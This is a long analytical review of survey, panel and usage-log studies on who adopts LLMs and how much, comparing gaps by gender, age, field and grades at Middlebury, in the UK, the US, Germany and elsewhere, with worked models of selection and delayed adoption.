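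When students start using AI depends on their circumstances as well as how keen they are. By spring 2024, sophomores were 19 percentage points more likely than the following year's first-years to have started. One semester later, the difference was five points and could easily be due to chance, because many first-years had started using AI for academic work in their first semester at college. A student who started in September 2024 may therefore have been a hesitant sophomore or a keen first-year who had just arrived.

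### From any use to daily use

The gap between men and women at Middlebury was about twice as wide for weekly use as for any use. The last two columns of the table below exclude non-users.

| Use of AI in fall 2024 | Women | Men | Gap in points | Adjusted gap | Women who use AI | Men who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 78.6% | 89.0% | 10.4 | 10.3 | – | – |
| At least a few times a month | 52.9% | 68.9% | 16.0 | 16.6 | 67.3% | 77.4% |
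| At least a few times a week | 27.9% | 49.8% | 21.9 | 20.5 | 35.5% | 56.0% |
| Daily or almost daily | 6.8% | 16.2% | 9.4 | 9.1 | 8.7% | 18.2% |

Among students who used AI at all, 56.0% of the men and 35.5% of the women used it every week. This gap of about 20 percentage points is well beyond its margin of error of roughly nine. Men were 2.4 times as likely as women to use AI every day, which is the largest relative gap in the table. The daily gap is small in percentage points because few people of either sex use AI every day.

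Most of the 21.9-point gap in weekly AI use between men and women at Middlebury arose among students who had already started using AI. If the same share of women as men had used AI, but only 35.5% of those women had still used it weekly, 31.6% of all women would have been weekly users, closing less than four points of the gap. If instead the share of women who had used AI had stayed the same, but 56.0% of them had used it weekly, as male users did, 44.0% of all women would have been weekly users, closing 16 points.

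Part of the gap between men and women in how often they use LLMs may reflect experience. Judging from the table of start dates, about 57% of the male users and 35% of the female users had started by fall 2023, so the men had had longer to form a habit. Contractor and Reyes analysed start dates and frequency separately, so their analysis does not show whether the early starters were also the heavy users. If they were, the gap in frequency might close as women gained experience.

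Gender, race, type of school, year and field together explained only 8.4% of the variation in whether students used AI and 10.7% of the variation in whether they used it weekly. The two figures are hard to compare because they refer to different levels of use, but there is no sign that these characteristics lose their influence once students start using AI.

### Field of study, grades and payment

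Field of study also predicted both steps, though not always in the same way.

| Field | Used AI | Used it weekly | Weekly users as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences | 87.4% | 38.2% | 44% |
| Social sciences | 85.0% | 44.9% | 53% |
| Humanities | 76.7% | 18.5% | 24% |
| Literature | 53.8% | 17.2% | 32% |
| Languages | 59.5% | 7.7% | 13% |

Humanities students were not clearly slower than natural science students to start using AI, with an adjusted gap of only three points by spring 2024. But the humanities students who used it were much less likely than natural science users to do so every week. They may find fewer weekly uses for a chatbot, or have stronger reasons to write unaided. The figures for literature and languages are much less certain, because only about 22 respondents had declared a major in literature and about 13 in languages.

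Students with lower grades used AI somewhat more. Contractor and Reyes split the students at the median of their first-year grades, which left out the current first-years. In the lower half, 87.1% used AI, compared with 80.8% in the upper half, but this difference could be chance. The difference was clearer for use at least a few times a month (68.5% compared with 54.1%). Daily use was less common in the lower half (9.8% compared with 13.7%), but so few students used AI daily that this is weak evidence of a reversal.

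Students who struggle may turn to AI for help, or heavy use of AI may lower grades. AI can't have affected the first-year grades of the seniors in this survey, who earned them before ChatGPT existed, but many students already used it when the sophomores earned theirs. Analysing the two groups separately would help to show which explanation is better, though each would be small.

At Middlebury, 11.4% of AI users paid for a subscription, which typically cost $20 a month. After adjustment, men were 10.2 percentage points more likely to pay than women, which implies that about 17% of male users and 7% of female users paid. Contractor and Reyes suggest that heavier users have more reason to pay. Subscriptions also raise usage limits and give access to more advanced models, so paying may in turn lead to heavier use. Only 10.0% of students knew that they had a free alternative, Microsoft Copilot,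 through the college.

### Helping the student or doing the work

Two students who use AI equally often can use it very differently. Contractor and Reyes distinguish augmentation, in which AI works with the student, from automation, in which it does the work for the student. To classify the ten tasks in their main survey, they recruited 51 undergraduates and 50 college instructors through Prolific in February 2026 and asked which description fitted each task better. Averaged over the two groups, 62% thought AI worked with the student when it explained concepts, but only 22% thought so when it summarised texts. Explaining concepts and summarising texts were the two most popular uses, reported by 85.1% and 79.1% of AI users at Middlebury.

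The four tasks that scored above 50%, and so counted as augmentation, were help with coding, explaining concepts, generating ideas and editing essays. Male users used AI for 5.3 points more of these tasks than female users did, and for 8.0 points more of the six automation tasks. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, so the mix of augmentation and automation did not clearly differ by gender. The mix differed more by field. Social scientists used AI for about as many augmentation tasks as natural scientists did, but for 7.3 points more of the automation tasks.

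This method classifies tasks, so it misses differences in how people carry them out. A student who asks for comments on a draft and one who has the draft rewritten are both "editing essays". Editing essays only just counted as augmentation, with a score of 50.4%.

Reading students' conversations gives a more direct measure, and it suggests a difference that the task list may have missed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some Middlebury students a ChatGPT account and then sorted those who used it by what they had asked for. An LLM put 10 of the 23 male users in the automation group, compared with 8 of the 50 other users. A research assistant sorted the same students and put five men and two others in that group. Both times the share was higher among men, but the total fell from 18 students to seven when the assistant did the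 sorting, so the size of any gender difference is very uncertain.

### What users do with LLMs

Several studies leave out non-users and group users by how they use LLMs. *Gender and functional differentiation in generative AI usage among Malaysian higher education* used latent profile analysis, which is similar to latent class analysis but suits ratings on a scale. The 443 students rated how often they used ChatGPT for each of 12 tasks, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

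| Profile | Share of students | Typical ratings | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Users | 14.9% | Below 1.9 for every task | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| Moderate Adopters | 31.8% | 3.4 for coding, 2.0 to 3.2 for everything else | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Academic Enthusiasts | 33.0% | About 4 for most academic tasks, 2.0 for coding | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| Comprehensive Users | 20.3% | 3.9 or more for every task | 21.8% | 16.1% |

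In this sample, gender had more to do with the kind of use than with the amount. Men and women were about equally likely to do very little with ChatGPT. Women were slightly more likely to do a great deal with it, though that difference could be due to chance. The two middle profiles differed clearly, with men leaning towards coding and women towards text. Men averaged 3.10 for coding and women 2.26, but their averages for academic writing, summarising and research help did not differ significantly.

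Adjusting for field did not remove the difference, but the fields were broad. "Applied sciences" put computer science together with medicine and architecture, so the men in that category may have had more programming to do. The number of profiles is also debatable. Two common measures of fit were better with five profiles than with four, and better still with six. The researchers kept four because another test showed no significant gain from a fifth, which would mainly have split the coding group into heavier and lighter coders. The paper also gives two counts of men and women in the sample, which differ by five people.

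Stojanov and colleagues, whose study Terzimehić and colleagues summarise, sorted 490 university students by how much they relied on ChatGPT for 13 tasks. Almost 40% relied on it little for any task, and about 10% relied on it heavily for all of them. The rest were "assignment delegators" (23.1%), who used it to draft assignments and do homework, "knowledge seekers" (16.5%), who used it to find and summarise material, and "proactive learners" (11.8%), who used it for feedback and planning. A delegator and a proactive learner might use ChatGPT equally often, so a survey that measured only frequency would group them together, even though the difference probably matters a lot to teachers.

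In the UK, types of use differ by age more consistently than by gender. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults through Prolific in December 2025, of whom 92.7% had used an LLM. Among the roughly 1,300 who used one at least weekly, they examined who used it at least occasionally for each of five purposes.

| Purpose | Share of weekly users | Odds ratio for ten more years of age | Odds ratio for men | Odds ratio for a degree |
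|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing, coding or looking up facts | 91% | 0.78 | 1.48 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Planning and brainstorming | 75% | 0.82 | 0.91 (not significant) | 1.45 |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.10 (not significant) |
| Deep conversation | 25% | 0.84 | 1.13 (not significant) | 1.12 (not significant) |
| Role-play | 14% | 0.77 | 1.51 | 1.31 (not significant) |

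Older users were less likely to use LLMs for each of these purposes, most noticeably for emotional support. If everyone in a group with the average rates were 20 years older, the share using LLMs for practical tasks would fall from 91% to about 86%, and the share using them for emotional support would fall from 31% to about 20%. Gender was a less consistent predictor. Men were less likely to seek emotional support and more likely to role-play.

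Only 4% of the adults Enock and Margetts surveyed were students, and their category of practical tasks combines study with office work and everyday searches. The survey still suggests that age continues to matter once people become regular users, but age, gender, education and political views together explained little of the variation (a pseudo R² of 0.01 to 0.04).

### Depth as the kind of tool

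Kim (2026), in *Accessible, but Not Adopted*, measures depth by the kind of tool rather than by frequency or purpose. The framework has four modes:

1. ordinary conversation with a chatbot;
2. extra features built into a chatbot, such as automated research or making images;
3. agents that plan and carry out the steps of building software, such as Claude Code;
4. writing code that connects an LLM to a program of one's own.

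Kim applied this to low-income students in the US who are first-generation, meaning their parents did not go to college. The evidence comes from 61 interviews: 15 long ones with such students at Harvard, 40 short ones with students at Tufts University and two public colleges in New York, three with directors of support programmes, and three with students from other backgrounds.

Almost all of the 55 first-generation, low-income students used LLMs, mostly to explain concepts and help with coursework. Two mentioned coding agents such as Claude Code, but Kim found no meaningful use of anything beyond chatbots. Many students outside computing thought more advanced tools were for "tech people" and did not see how such tools would help their careers. Some believed they would need to understand the mathematics behind AI. Others did not know where to begin, had few friends who used them, or lacked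 the time and money to experiment.

The interviews give plausible reasons why students stop at chatbots, but three students recruited through personal contacts are far too few to show that poorer students stop there more often than richer ones. Students from richer families might also use little besides chatbots, particularly if they study law or literature. Kim bases the proposed remedies, such as showing students what a tool could do in their own field, on the interviews and has not tested them separately.

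The four modes rank tools by how much technical control they give users, not by how much users learn with them. A student who spends an hour a day arguing with a chatbot about Kant stays in the first mode, while one who asks for a single picture reaches the second. The framework is therefore better suited to questions about technical skills than to questions about studying.

### When everyone takes the same course

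Differences in how much people use LLMs might come from differences in the work they have to do. Comparing people on the same course is one way to check this. In *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs*, Lepp (2026) surveyed adults on two Estonian MOOCs (massive open online courses, open to anyone) that taught beginners to program. One lasted four weeks. The other lasted eight and had twice as many programming assignments each week. On the short course 187 people responded, and on the long one 182, about 80% of those enrolled.

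On the short course, 75.9% had used generative AI at least once, compared with 82.4% on the long one. Neither adoption nor frequency among users differed significantly by gender, age, education or programming experience. The samples are too small to rule out a gender gap in adoption like Middlebury's. Across both courses, 80.6% of men and 78.6% of women had used generative AI, a gap of two percentage points with a margin of error of about nine.

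The result for frequency is more informative. In random pairs of one male and one female AI user at Middlebury, the man uses AI more often about 48% of the time and the woman about 26%, a 22-point lead for men. In the Estonian courses, women lead by 10 points on the short course and 2 on the long one. Even at the end of the 95% intervals most favourable to men, men would lead by only about 11 points on the short course and 16 on the long one. Any lead men had in frequency was therefore smaller on these courses than at Middlebury.

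Giving everyone the same assignments may have removed some of the usual reasons for a gap. But women who choose to take an online programming course may be unusually keen on technology. More than 70% of the learners were women, and their average age was about 37, so they are not a close match for American undergraduates.

Among people who used AI, those on the longer course used it more often, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 1 (once) to 5 (weekly), compared with 2.1 on the short course. Those on the longer course were also more likely to use it to find errors in code (88.7% compared with 76.1%). Lepp concludes that the course may matter more than the learner. Some of the difference is probably because eight weeks of harder assignments give more occasions to ask for help than four weeks of easier ones. Learners also chose their course, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

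### Why users can look alike when men and women differ

The Middlebury and UK surveys contradict the claim that demographics affect who starts using LLMs but not how deeply people engage with them afterwards. The best support for the claim comes from profiles of German and Malaysian users, in which men and women were about equally likely to use LLMs for nearly everything. But these profiles leave out non-users, which can hide a gender difference because the men and women who start using LLMs are not a random sample.

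Suppose interest in LLMs is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among both men and women. Men start using an LLM if their interest is above 40, while women start only if it is above 60, perhaps because they worry more about being accused of cheating. Among those who start, a man's amount of use equals his interest, and a woman's is 10 units lower than that of a man with the same interest.

| | Men | Women |
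|---|---|---|
| Share who start | 60% | 40% |
| Average interest of those who start | 70 | 80 |
| Average use among those who start | 70 | 70 |
| Average use if everyone started | 50 | 40 |

A study of users would find no gender difference, since men and women both average 70. Yet women use the LLM less than men at every level of interest. Women need more interest than men to start using it, so those with moderate interest don't start. The women who do start are therefore more interested on average than the men, which exactly offsets their lower use at each level.

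Now suppose that the worry about cheating and other obstacles disappear, and everybody starts using LLMs. Male users then average 50 and female users 40. A researcher who repeated the study would report that a gender gap had opened among users, although nobody's interest had changed and women had always used LLMs less than men with the same level of interest.

Selection of this kind may have affected some of the results on age. Draxler and colleagues found in early 2023 that users in late middle age used LLMs more often than young users did. Few people of that age had started by then, so those who had were probably unusually keen. At Middlebury, if women needed more interest than men before they started, the 20-point gap in weekly use among users understates the difference between equally interested men and women.

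### Two-part and selection models

Researchers who have data on both users and non-users can analyse the two steps separately. In a two-part model, also called a hurdle model, they use

average use in a group = share who have started × average use among those who have started

One regression, usually logistic, covers everyone and estimates whether each person has started using an LLM. A second covers only users and estimates how much they use it. Each characteristic therefore has two estimated effects, which can go in opposite directions, as Draxler and colleagues found for age.

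To study starting separately from later use, a survey needs many people who have started using an LLM and many who have not. The German survey of everyday learning had only 15 people who had never used an LLM, and the Malaysian study had none. The Middlebury survey had about 100 students who were not using AI. The survey should also distinguish people who have never started from those who have stopped. Session counts from usage logs would measure the amount of use better than answers such as "often".

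A two-part model describes both steps correctly but does not remove the effect of selection. In the invented example, average use across everyone, counting non-users as zero, is 42 for men (60% × 70) and 28 for women (40% × 70). The model would attribute the whole gap of 14 to starting. But if women's bar fell to the level of men's, 60% of women would start and those users would average 60. Women's overall average would rise only to 36, leaving a gap of 6. Adding each person's interest to the second regression would reveal the hidden difference of 10 units, if researchers had measured that interest before people started.

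When researchers have no measure of interest, they can try a selection model. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It assumes that unmeasured influences, such as interest, affect both starting and later use, and that they follow a bell curve. Average use among users is then

b + ρ × σ × λ

Here b is the group's average use if everyone started, ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on starting and those on later use, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured influences on later use. λ measures how unusual the people who start are, and it grows as their share of the group shrinks. It is about 0.2 when 89% of a group has started and about 2.0 when 6% has.

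This gives a rough limit on how large a difference selection can hide. At Middlebury's final rates of 89% for men and 79% for women, λ is 0.21 and 0.37. Even if ρ were 1, selection could hide a difference in use of only about 0.16 standard deviations. Before spring 2023, when roughly 14% of the men and 6% of the women had started, it could have hidden a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. If the bell curve is a fair assumption, studies of the first users are therefore the most likely to miss a real difference.

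ρ is hard to estimate because the figures in the invented example would look the same if interest had nothing to do with starting. For instance, 60% of men and 40% of women might happen to have a friend who showed them a chatbot, and everyone who saw one might have started using it, averaging 70 units of use. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a factor that leads more people to start but has no effect on how much they use the LLM afterwards. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve.

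Inviting randomly chosen students to use an LLM might show whether interest or chance meetings with friends decide who starts. Suppose the invitation lowered women's bar for starting from 60 to 40. If interest decides who starts, the women it brought in would average only 40 units of use. If chance meetings decide it, they would average 70, like everyone else. The invitation would have to only prompt students to start. A training session would be unsuitable because it would also teach them new uses, which would change how much they used the LLM later.

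## Repeated surveys and panels: how the gaps moved from 2023 to 2026

### How a delay makes a gap open and close

A survey can find a wide gender gap even if women end up using LLMs as much as men, because women may simply start a little later. Suppose that in each group the share of people who have started follows a logistic curve, a common formula for the S-shape that Rogers described:

share who have started = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (t − m)))

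Here t is the number of months since the tool appeared, and m is the midpoint, the month by which half the group has started. The slope of 0.3 a month sets how fast use spreads. Men's midpoint is month 12 and women's is month 15. The last two columns of the table show a different case, in which one woman in five never starts and the rest start as promptly as men.

| Month | Men | Women, three months behind | Gap in points | Women, if a fifth never start | Gap in points |
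|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.6 | 2.1% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 14.2% | 6.3% | 7.9 | 11.3% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 50.0% | 28.9% | 21.1 | 40.0% | 10.0 |
| 13.5 | 61.1% | 38.9% | 22.1 | 48.9% | 12.2 |
| 18 | 85.8% | 71.1% | 14.7 | 68.7% | 17.2 |
| 24 | 97.3% | 93.7% | 3.6 | 77.9% | 19.5 |

With the delay, women are always exactly three months behind, but the gap is about 2 percentage points in month 0, 22 in month 13.5 and 4 in month 24. The odds ratio stays at 2.46 because the odds of having started on this curve multiply by e^0.3, or 1.35, every month, and so by 1.35³ = 2.46 over three months. A steady odds ratio therefore does not prove that a difference will last.

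If a fifth of women never start, the gap between men and women widens to 20 points and stays there. The share of men who have started is always 1.25 times the share of women, but the odds ratio rises from about 1.3 to about 10 by month 24.

The gap grows during the first year whether women start later or differ lastingly from men, so early surveys can't distinguish a delay from a lasting difference. Later surveys can, preferably by measuring how long women take to reach a level of adoption that men have already reached. If there is only a delay, women reach every level three months after men. If the difference is lasting, men pass 80% in month 17 and women never do. At Middlebury, the start dates that students reported to Contractor and Reyes show a gap that widened and then narrowed, as expected with a delay.

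Adoption also follows a different timeline for each level of use. People usually try a chatbot before they use one every day, so the gap in daily use may still be widening while the gap in trying one is narrowing.

### Men and women in the United States

The gender gap in whether US adults use chatbots at all has closed. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) compares a survey from 2024 with one of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

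| Use of chatbots | Men | Women | Gap in points | Men's rate ÷ women's | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| Ever, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Daily, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 | 1.35 | 1.48 |

The 3-point difference in 2026 could be due to chance, and it is much smaller than a fixed delay would predict, because a fixed delay produces the widest gap when about half of people have started. If the odds ratio had stayed at 1.64 while women's use rose to 47%, men's use would have reached 59%. The delay itself also seems to have shortened. Women's use rose by 19 points in about two years, so at a steady pace they reached the men's 2024 level after roughly 14 months. By February 2026 they were about four months behind. A fixed delay could explain the narrower gap only if use among adults were already levelling off near 50%.

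A change of wording may have helped to close the gap between men and women. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, while the 2026 figures cover people who say they "ever use" one. A man who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and gave it up would count as a user under the older wording but probably not under the newer one. If more men than women had tried chatbots and stopped, the new wording would shrink the gap even with no new women users.

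The wording can't explain the gap in daily use. Among people who use chatbots, about 54% of men and 43% of women use them every day (daily users divided by all users). Men also use a wider range of products. ChatGPT is used by 44% of each sex, so a survey that asked only about ChatGPT would find no gender gap. But 29% of men and 20% of women use Gemini, and 22% of men and 13% of women use Microsoft's Copilot.

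### A worldwide gap that stopped narrowing

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time* (Cranney, Delecourt and Koning, 2026) reached a less hopeful result. This synthesis of 76 sources covering more than 100 countries puts adoption at 47.8% among men and 39.3% among women. The sources that report on both sexes have about 319,000 respondents in total. The relative gap, 22% over the whole period, narrowed at first but has held at around 16% since early 2025, according to Ethier (2026) in *Harvard Research*. Estimates of web traffic also show women spending less time in the tools.

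If women simply started later than men, the relative gap would keep falling as use spread. In the invented example, it falls from 142% in month 0 to 4% in month 24. A relative gap that stays the same while use rises looks more like the case in which some women never start.

But a synthesis draws on different studies each year, and a change in the mix of studies can hide a change in the gap. Adoption varies widely between countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. The share who used generative AI for their jobs ranged from under 3% in some countries to about a quarter in others. If newer studies come from countries where use has only begun to spread, the pooled gap could stay the same even as the gap narrowed in every country.

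The gap also depends on how much use is counted. Pew's figures for 2026 give a relative gap of 6% for any use and 35% for daily use. Averaging men's two rates, and then women's, would give a relative gap of 15%, very close to the worldwide figure. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a synthesis that mixes light and heavy use could report a persistent gap in a country where equal shares of men and women use chatbots. The two results can therefore both be right, because American women have caught up in using chatbots at all, while women across the world still use AI less when the measures include frequent use and the countries include late starters.

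Gaps can also move in opposite directions for different kinds of use. In the UK government's surveys of adults, the gap in weekly personal use grew from 4.6 to 5.7 points between 2023 and 2024, while the gap in weekly use at work shrank from 3.5 to 2.2 points, though both changes are within the margin of error.

Cranney and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks as people become familiar with AI, but that obstacles in institutions, workplaces and society will keep it from closing on its own. The first claim is hard to test with overall usage figures, because the gap would also shrink as use spreads if women were simply starting later. The second has some support from a German survey reported by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. Where employers offered no training, 21% of men and 14% of women used AI at least monthly. Where employers did offer it, the figures were 21% and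 20%. However, employers who offer training may differ in other ways, for instance by giving women more work that suits AI. In Denmark, men were more likely than women to sign up for voluntary information about ChatGPT, so whether training narrows the gap may depend on how employers offer it.

### Students in the UK

In the Higher Education Policy Institute's surveys of UK undergraduates, the share using AI for assessed work rose from 53% in the 2024 survey to 88% in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The institute switched pollsters after the 2024 survey, from the university admissions service UCAS to the company Savanta, so part of the first increase may come from reaching a different set of students.

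In its summary of the 2025 survey, republished by Smart Thinking (2025), the institute concluded that the digital divide appeared to have widened since 2024. Men, wealthier students and those on science and technology courses were more enthusiastic about AI. A year later, Stephenson and Armstrong judged that the gender gap had narrowed, although men still used AI more often.

These conclusions can hardly refer to whether students use AI at all, because when 95% do and about half of students are women, the gap can't be much more than 10 points even if every non-user is a woman. The gap probably widened in enthusiasm and heavier use. The clearest published figures on gender are about whether students had used AI at school before they arrived. In the 2025 survey, 53% of men and 38% of women said they had. In 2026, it was 59% and 46%. The gap narrowed by two or three points, but with about 1,000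 students in each survey, that could easily be chance.

Differences by subject and background were still clear in 2026. In science and technology, 59% of students had used AI at school, compared with 41% in the arts and humanities. Students whose household's main earner had a professional, managerial or other office job were more likely than other students to generate text with AI (59% compared with 51%) and to write code with it (20% compared with 13%). Stephenson and Armstrong doubt that cost is always the reason, because free versions of ChatGPT exist.

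The share of students who said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI fell from 53% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. The share who said the same about false answers fell from 51% to 35%. Women had been more worried than men about both in 2025, so the decline could have helped them catch up. The institute would have to compare how much these fears fell among women and men to check this.

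### Teenagers in the United States

Teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. The New York Times' *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 13% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 54% in 2025. The first two surveys covered only ChatGPT and the third covered chatbots in general, which exaggerates the last rise, though probably not by much. About nine in ten US adults who use chatbots use ChatGPT. If the same holds for teenagers and schoolwork, about 48% of teenagers would have used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2025.

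Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that boys and girls used chatbots at similar rates in autumn 2025, and for mostly the same tasks. But 41% of boys expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives, compared with 30% of girls. Among adults, women are also far more pessimistic about AI than men but about as likely to use a chatbot. This counts against the idea that worry about AI's effects keeps girls or women from starting to use it, although it may still affect how often women do.

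About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with roughly half of White teenagers. This is the opposite of the older digital divide, in which minorities got online later.

### Which age differences shrank

Age differences have persisted more than the gender gap, at least among older adults. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) uses the same surveys of US adults.

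| Age | Ever use, 2024 | Ever use, 2026 | Points behind under-30s, 2024 | Points behind under-30s, 2026 | Use daily, 2026 | Daily users as a share of users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | – | – | 31% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 14 | 5 | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 30 | 24 | 19% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 43 | 43 | 7% | 30% |

People in their thirties and forties have almost caught up with the under-30s, and chatbot users in this age group are more likely than younger users to use them every day, perhaps because more of them have office jobs. People aged 50 to 64 have narrowed the gap slightly. Those aged 65 and over are still 43 points behind the under-30s, even though their use has nearly doubled. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups has narrowed somewhat when measured by the odds ratio, which fell from about 9.0 to 6.5.

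Each of the two older age groups seems to be about two years behind the next younger one. In 2026, people aged 50 to 64 had reached the level of people aged 30 to 49 two years earlier (42% and 41%), and the over-65s had almost reached the earlier level of people aged 50 to 64 (23% and 25%). This pattern is consistent with delayed adoption, but it doesn't guarantee that the oldest group's figure will keep rising.

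Among the over-65s, 70% had heard at least a little about chatbots, compared with 95% of the under-30s. This difference in awareness explains only a small part of the age gap in chatbot use, because among people who had heard of chatbots, about 33% of the over-65s and 69% of the under-30s used them, a gap of 36 points.

### Why a changing group need not contain changing people

Most of these figures come from repeated cross-sectional surveys, which compare totals from one year to the next but don't show which students started or stopped using LLMs. If 60 out of 100 students use an LLM one year and 60 do the next, they may be the same 60, or 20 may have stopped while 20 others started. In the second case, two in five students changed what they do, but the total stayed the same.

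Survey totals can also change when no individual's answer does. In the UK series, the share of students who had used AI at school rose from 44% in the 2025 survey to 51% in the 2026 survey. Students can't add to their school experience after leaving school, so if the samples are comparable and students remember correctly, the rise must come from new students replacing those who graduated. About a third of undergraduates are replaced each year, so the share who had used AI at school would have to be about 21 percentage points higher among the new students than among those who left.

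People also change age groups between surveys. About a tenth of the Americans who were 30 to 49 in 2026 had been under 30 two years earlier, and they brought their habits with them. This probably accounts for only about two points of that group's 20-point rise. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could link the answers of anyone who took part in both years, but the published comparisons use only the totals.

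### Panels of students

A German panel confirms that individual students changed their media use. In *Changes in University Students' Media Use since the Introduction of ChatGPT*, Trierweiler, Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia and colleagues (2026) surveyed students at nine universities in winter 2023–24, winter 2024–25 and summer 2025. They matched 507 people who answered the first survey and one of the later two. Students rated how often they used each source for their studies, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day).

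Between their two surveys, these students' use of ChatGPT rose by an average of 1.84 points, while their use of textbooks fell by 1.10. YouTube, Wikipedia and online news fell by less than half a point each. The researchers compared each student's answers across the two surveys, which removes the influence of anything that stays fixed, such as gender or schooling. Every extra point of ChatGPT use went with 0.36 points less textbook use. At that rate, the rise in ChatGPT use could account for 0.66 points, or about 60%, of the fall in textbook use. But courses may also require fewer textbooks in later semesters, and the researchers warn against concluding that ChatGPT caused the fall.

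Across all three surveys, men scored 0.20 points higher than women on ChatGPT use. The average student's own increase was about nine times as large, so the date of the survey mattered far more than gender. Older students used ChatGPT less, unlike the older American undergraduates in the survey by Baek and colleagues. Economics students used it most, and social science students scored 0.37 points lower. Non-native German speakers scored 0.23 points higher than native speakers.

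The regression behind the 0.20 pools the three surveys, so it doesn't show whether the gender gap grew or shrank. It also adjusts for how competent students felt with ChatGPT, which would hide part of the gap if men felt more competent. Comparing the average change among the matched men with that among the matched women would show how the gap moved.

Trierweiler and colleagues say that male, younger and higher-achieving students adopt LLMs more readily, and therefore recommend more support for older and female students. But in their own results, students with better school-leaving grades used ChatGPT less, which agrees with the finding at Middlebury that students with lower grades used AI somewhat more. The panel may also overstate the rise, because only a fifth of the first sample could be matched and students interested in AI may have been more willing to answer twice.

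A much larger panel followed over 26,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for 30 months. The share who said they used AI rose from almost zero to about 80%, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. Much of the rise coincided with the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of new models in September 2024 and January 2025. Such jumps do not fit a smooth logistic curve. If many pupils started because a good tool became available, their start dates are a weaker measure of how keen each of them was.

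### People who stop

Stopping can keep a gap open after everybody has tried an LLM. Suppose that each semester a share s of non-users start and a share d of users stop. Use settles at the level where the number starting equals the number stopping:

settled share of users = s / (s + d)

If 30% of non-users of each sex start each semester, but 5% of male users and 10% of female users stop, use settles at 86% for men and 75% for women, a lasting gap of 11 points. Yet after five years about 97% of both sexes would have used an LLM, so a survey that asked "have you ever used one?" would show no gap. A university that saw the 11-point gap might try to persuade women to start using LLMs, when it would need to find out why more of them stop.

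Few studies directly measure whether students stop using AI. The Middlebury survey could not show whether the few students who had given up AI that semester had stopped for good. A Dutch panel comes closer because it followed students who had already used ChatGPT for their studies. It began with 355 students, and 222 of them answered the same questions eight months later, during ChatGPT's first year or so. Their average use fell from 3.67 to 3.05 on a seven-point scale.

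This is compatible with the rise in Germany. The Dutch panel left out students who had never used ChatGPT, so it could record students giving up but not starting for the first time. The German panel included both users and non-users and continued into 2025, after the tools had improved. The Dutch scale also averaged students' agreement with several statements about their use, so a lower average could mean that some stopped or that most cut back.

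Over the same eight months, students' trust in ChatGPT fell from 3.84 to 3.08, and their sense of control over using it fell from 4.93 to 3.50. New university rules may have reduced that sense of control. Students whose trust fell most also tended to cut their use most, but disappointing answers could have lowered both. Unease about ChatGPT faded, so growing discomfort with a humanlike machine can't explain the decline.

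The panel is hard to interpret because students who used ChatGPT more in the first survey tended to use it less than others in the second (a correlation of −0.25). Heavy users of almost anything normally remain heavier users than other people eight months later. Perhaps many of the keenest early users were only experimenting and lost interest. The two sets of answers may also have been matched incorrectly, which would make the results about individual students unreliable but would not affect the fall in average use.

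## Usage logs: who opens the tool and who comes back

Panels such as the Dutch one depend on students to answer twice and to estimate their own use each time. A usage log avoids both problems, because the software records every visit under the same account. Two large logs come from AI tutors that universities supplied to their students, and some of the group differences in them are the reverse of those found in most surveys.

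### One university's assistant

IU International University of Applied Sciences, in Germany, gives its distance students a chatbot called Syntea, which runs on OpenAI's GPT models. It answers questions about course material, tutors students and trains them for exams. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (Schaaff, Stierstorfer and Hekkel, 2026) reports that 44,035 of 76,485 students (57.6%) used it at least once in February 2025.

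| Group | Students | Used Syntea that month |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49,500 | 59.05% |
| Men | 26,876 | 54.94% |
| Gender recorded as "diverse" | 109 | 34.86% |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2012) | 39,343 | 63.66% |
| Generation Y (born 1981–1996) | 32,675 | 51.39% |
| Generation X (born 1965–1980) | 4,335 | 50.27% |
| Baby boomers (born 1946–1964) | 132 | 37.88% |

Use drops by 12 percentage points between Generations Z and Y but by only one between Y and X, whereas surveys of adults usually find a steady decline with age. Schaaff and colleagues suggest that the stage of study explains part of the drop. More of the youngest students are in the early semesters of a bachelor's degree, when most courses offer Syntea. Projects, seminars and the thesis come later, and Syntea is often unavailable for them.

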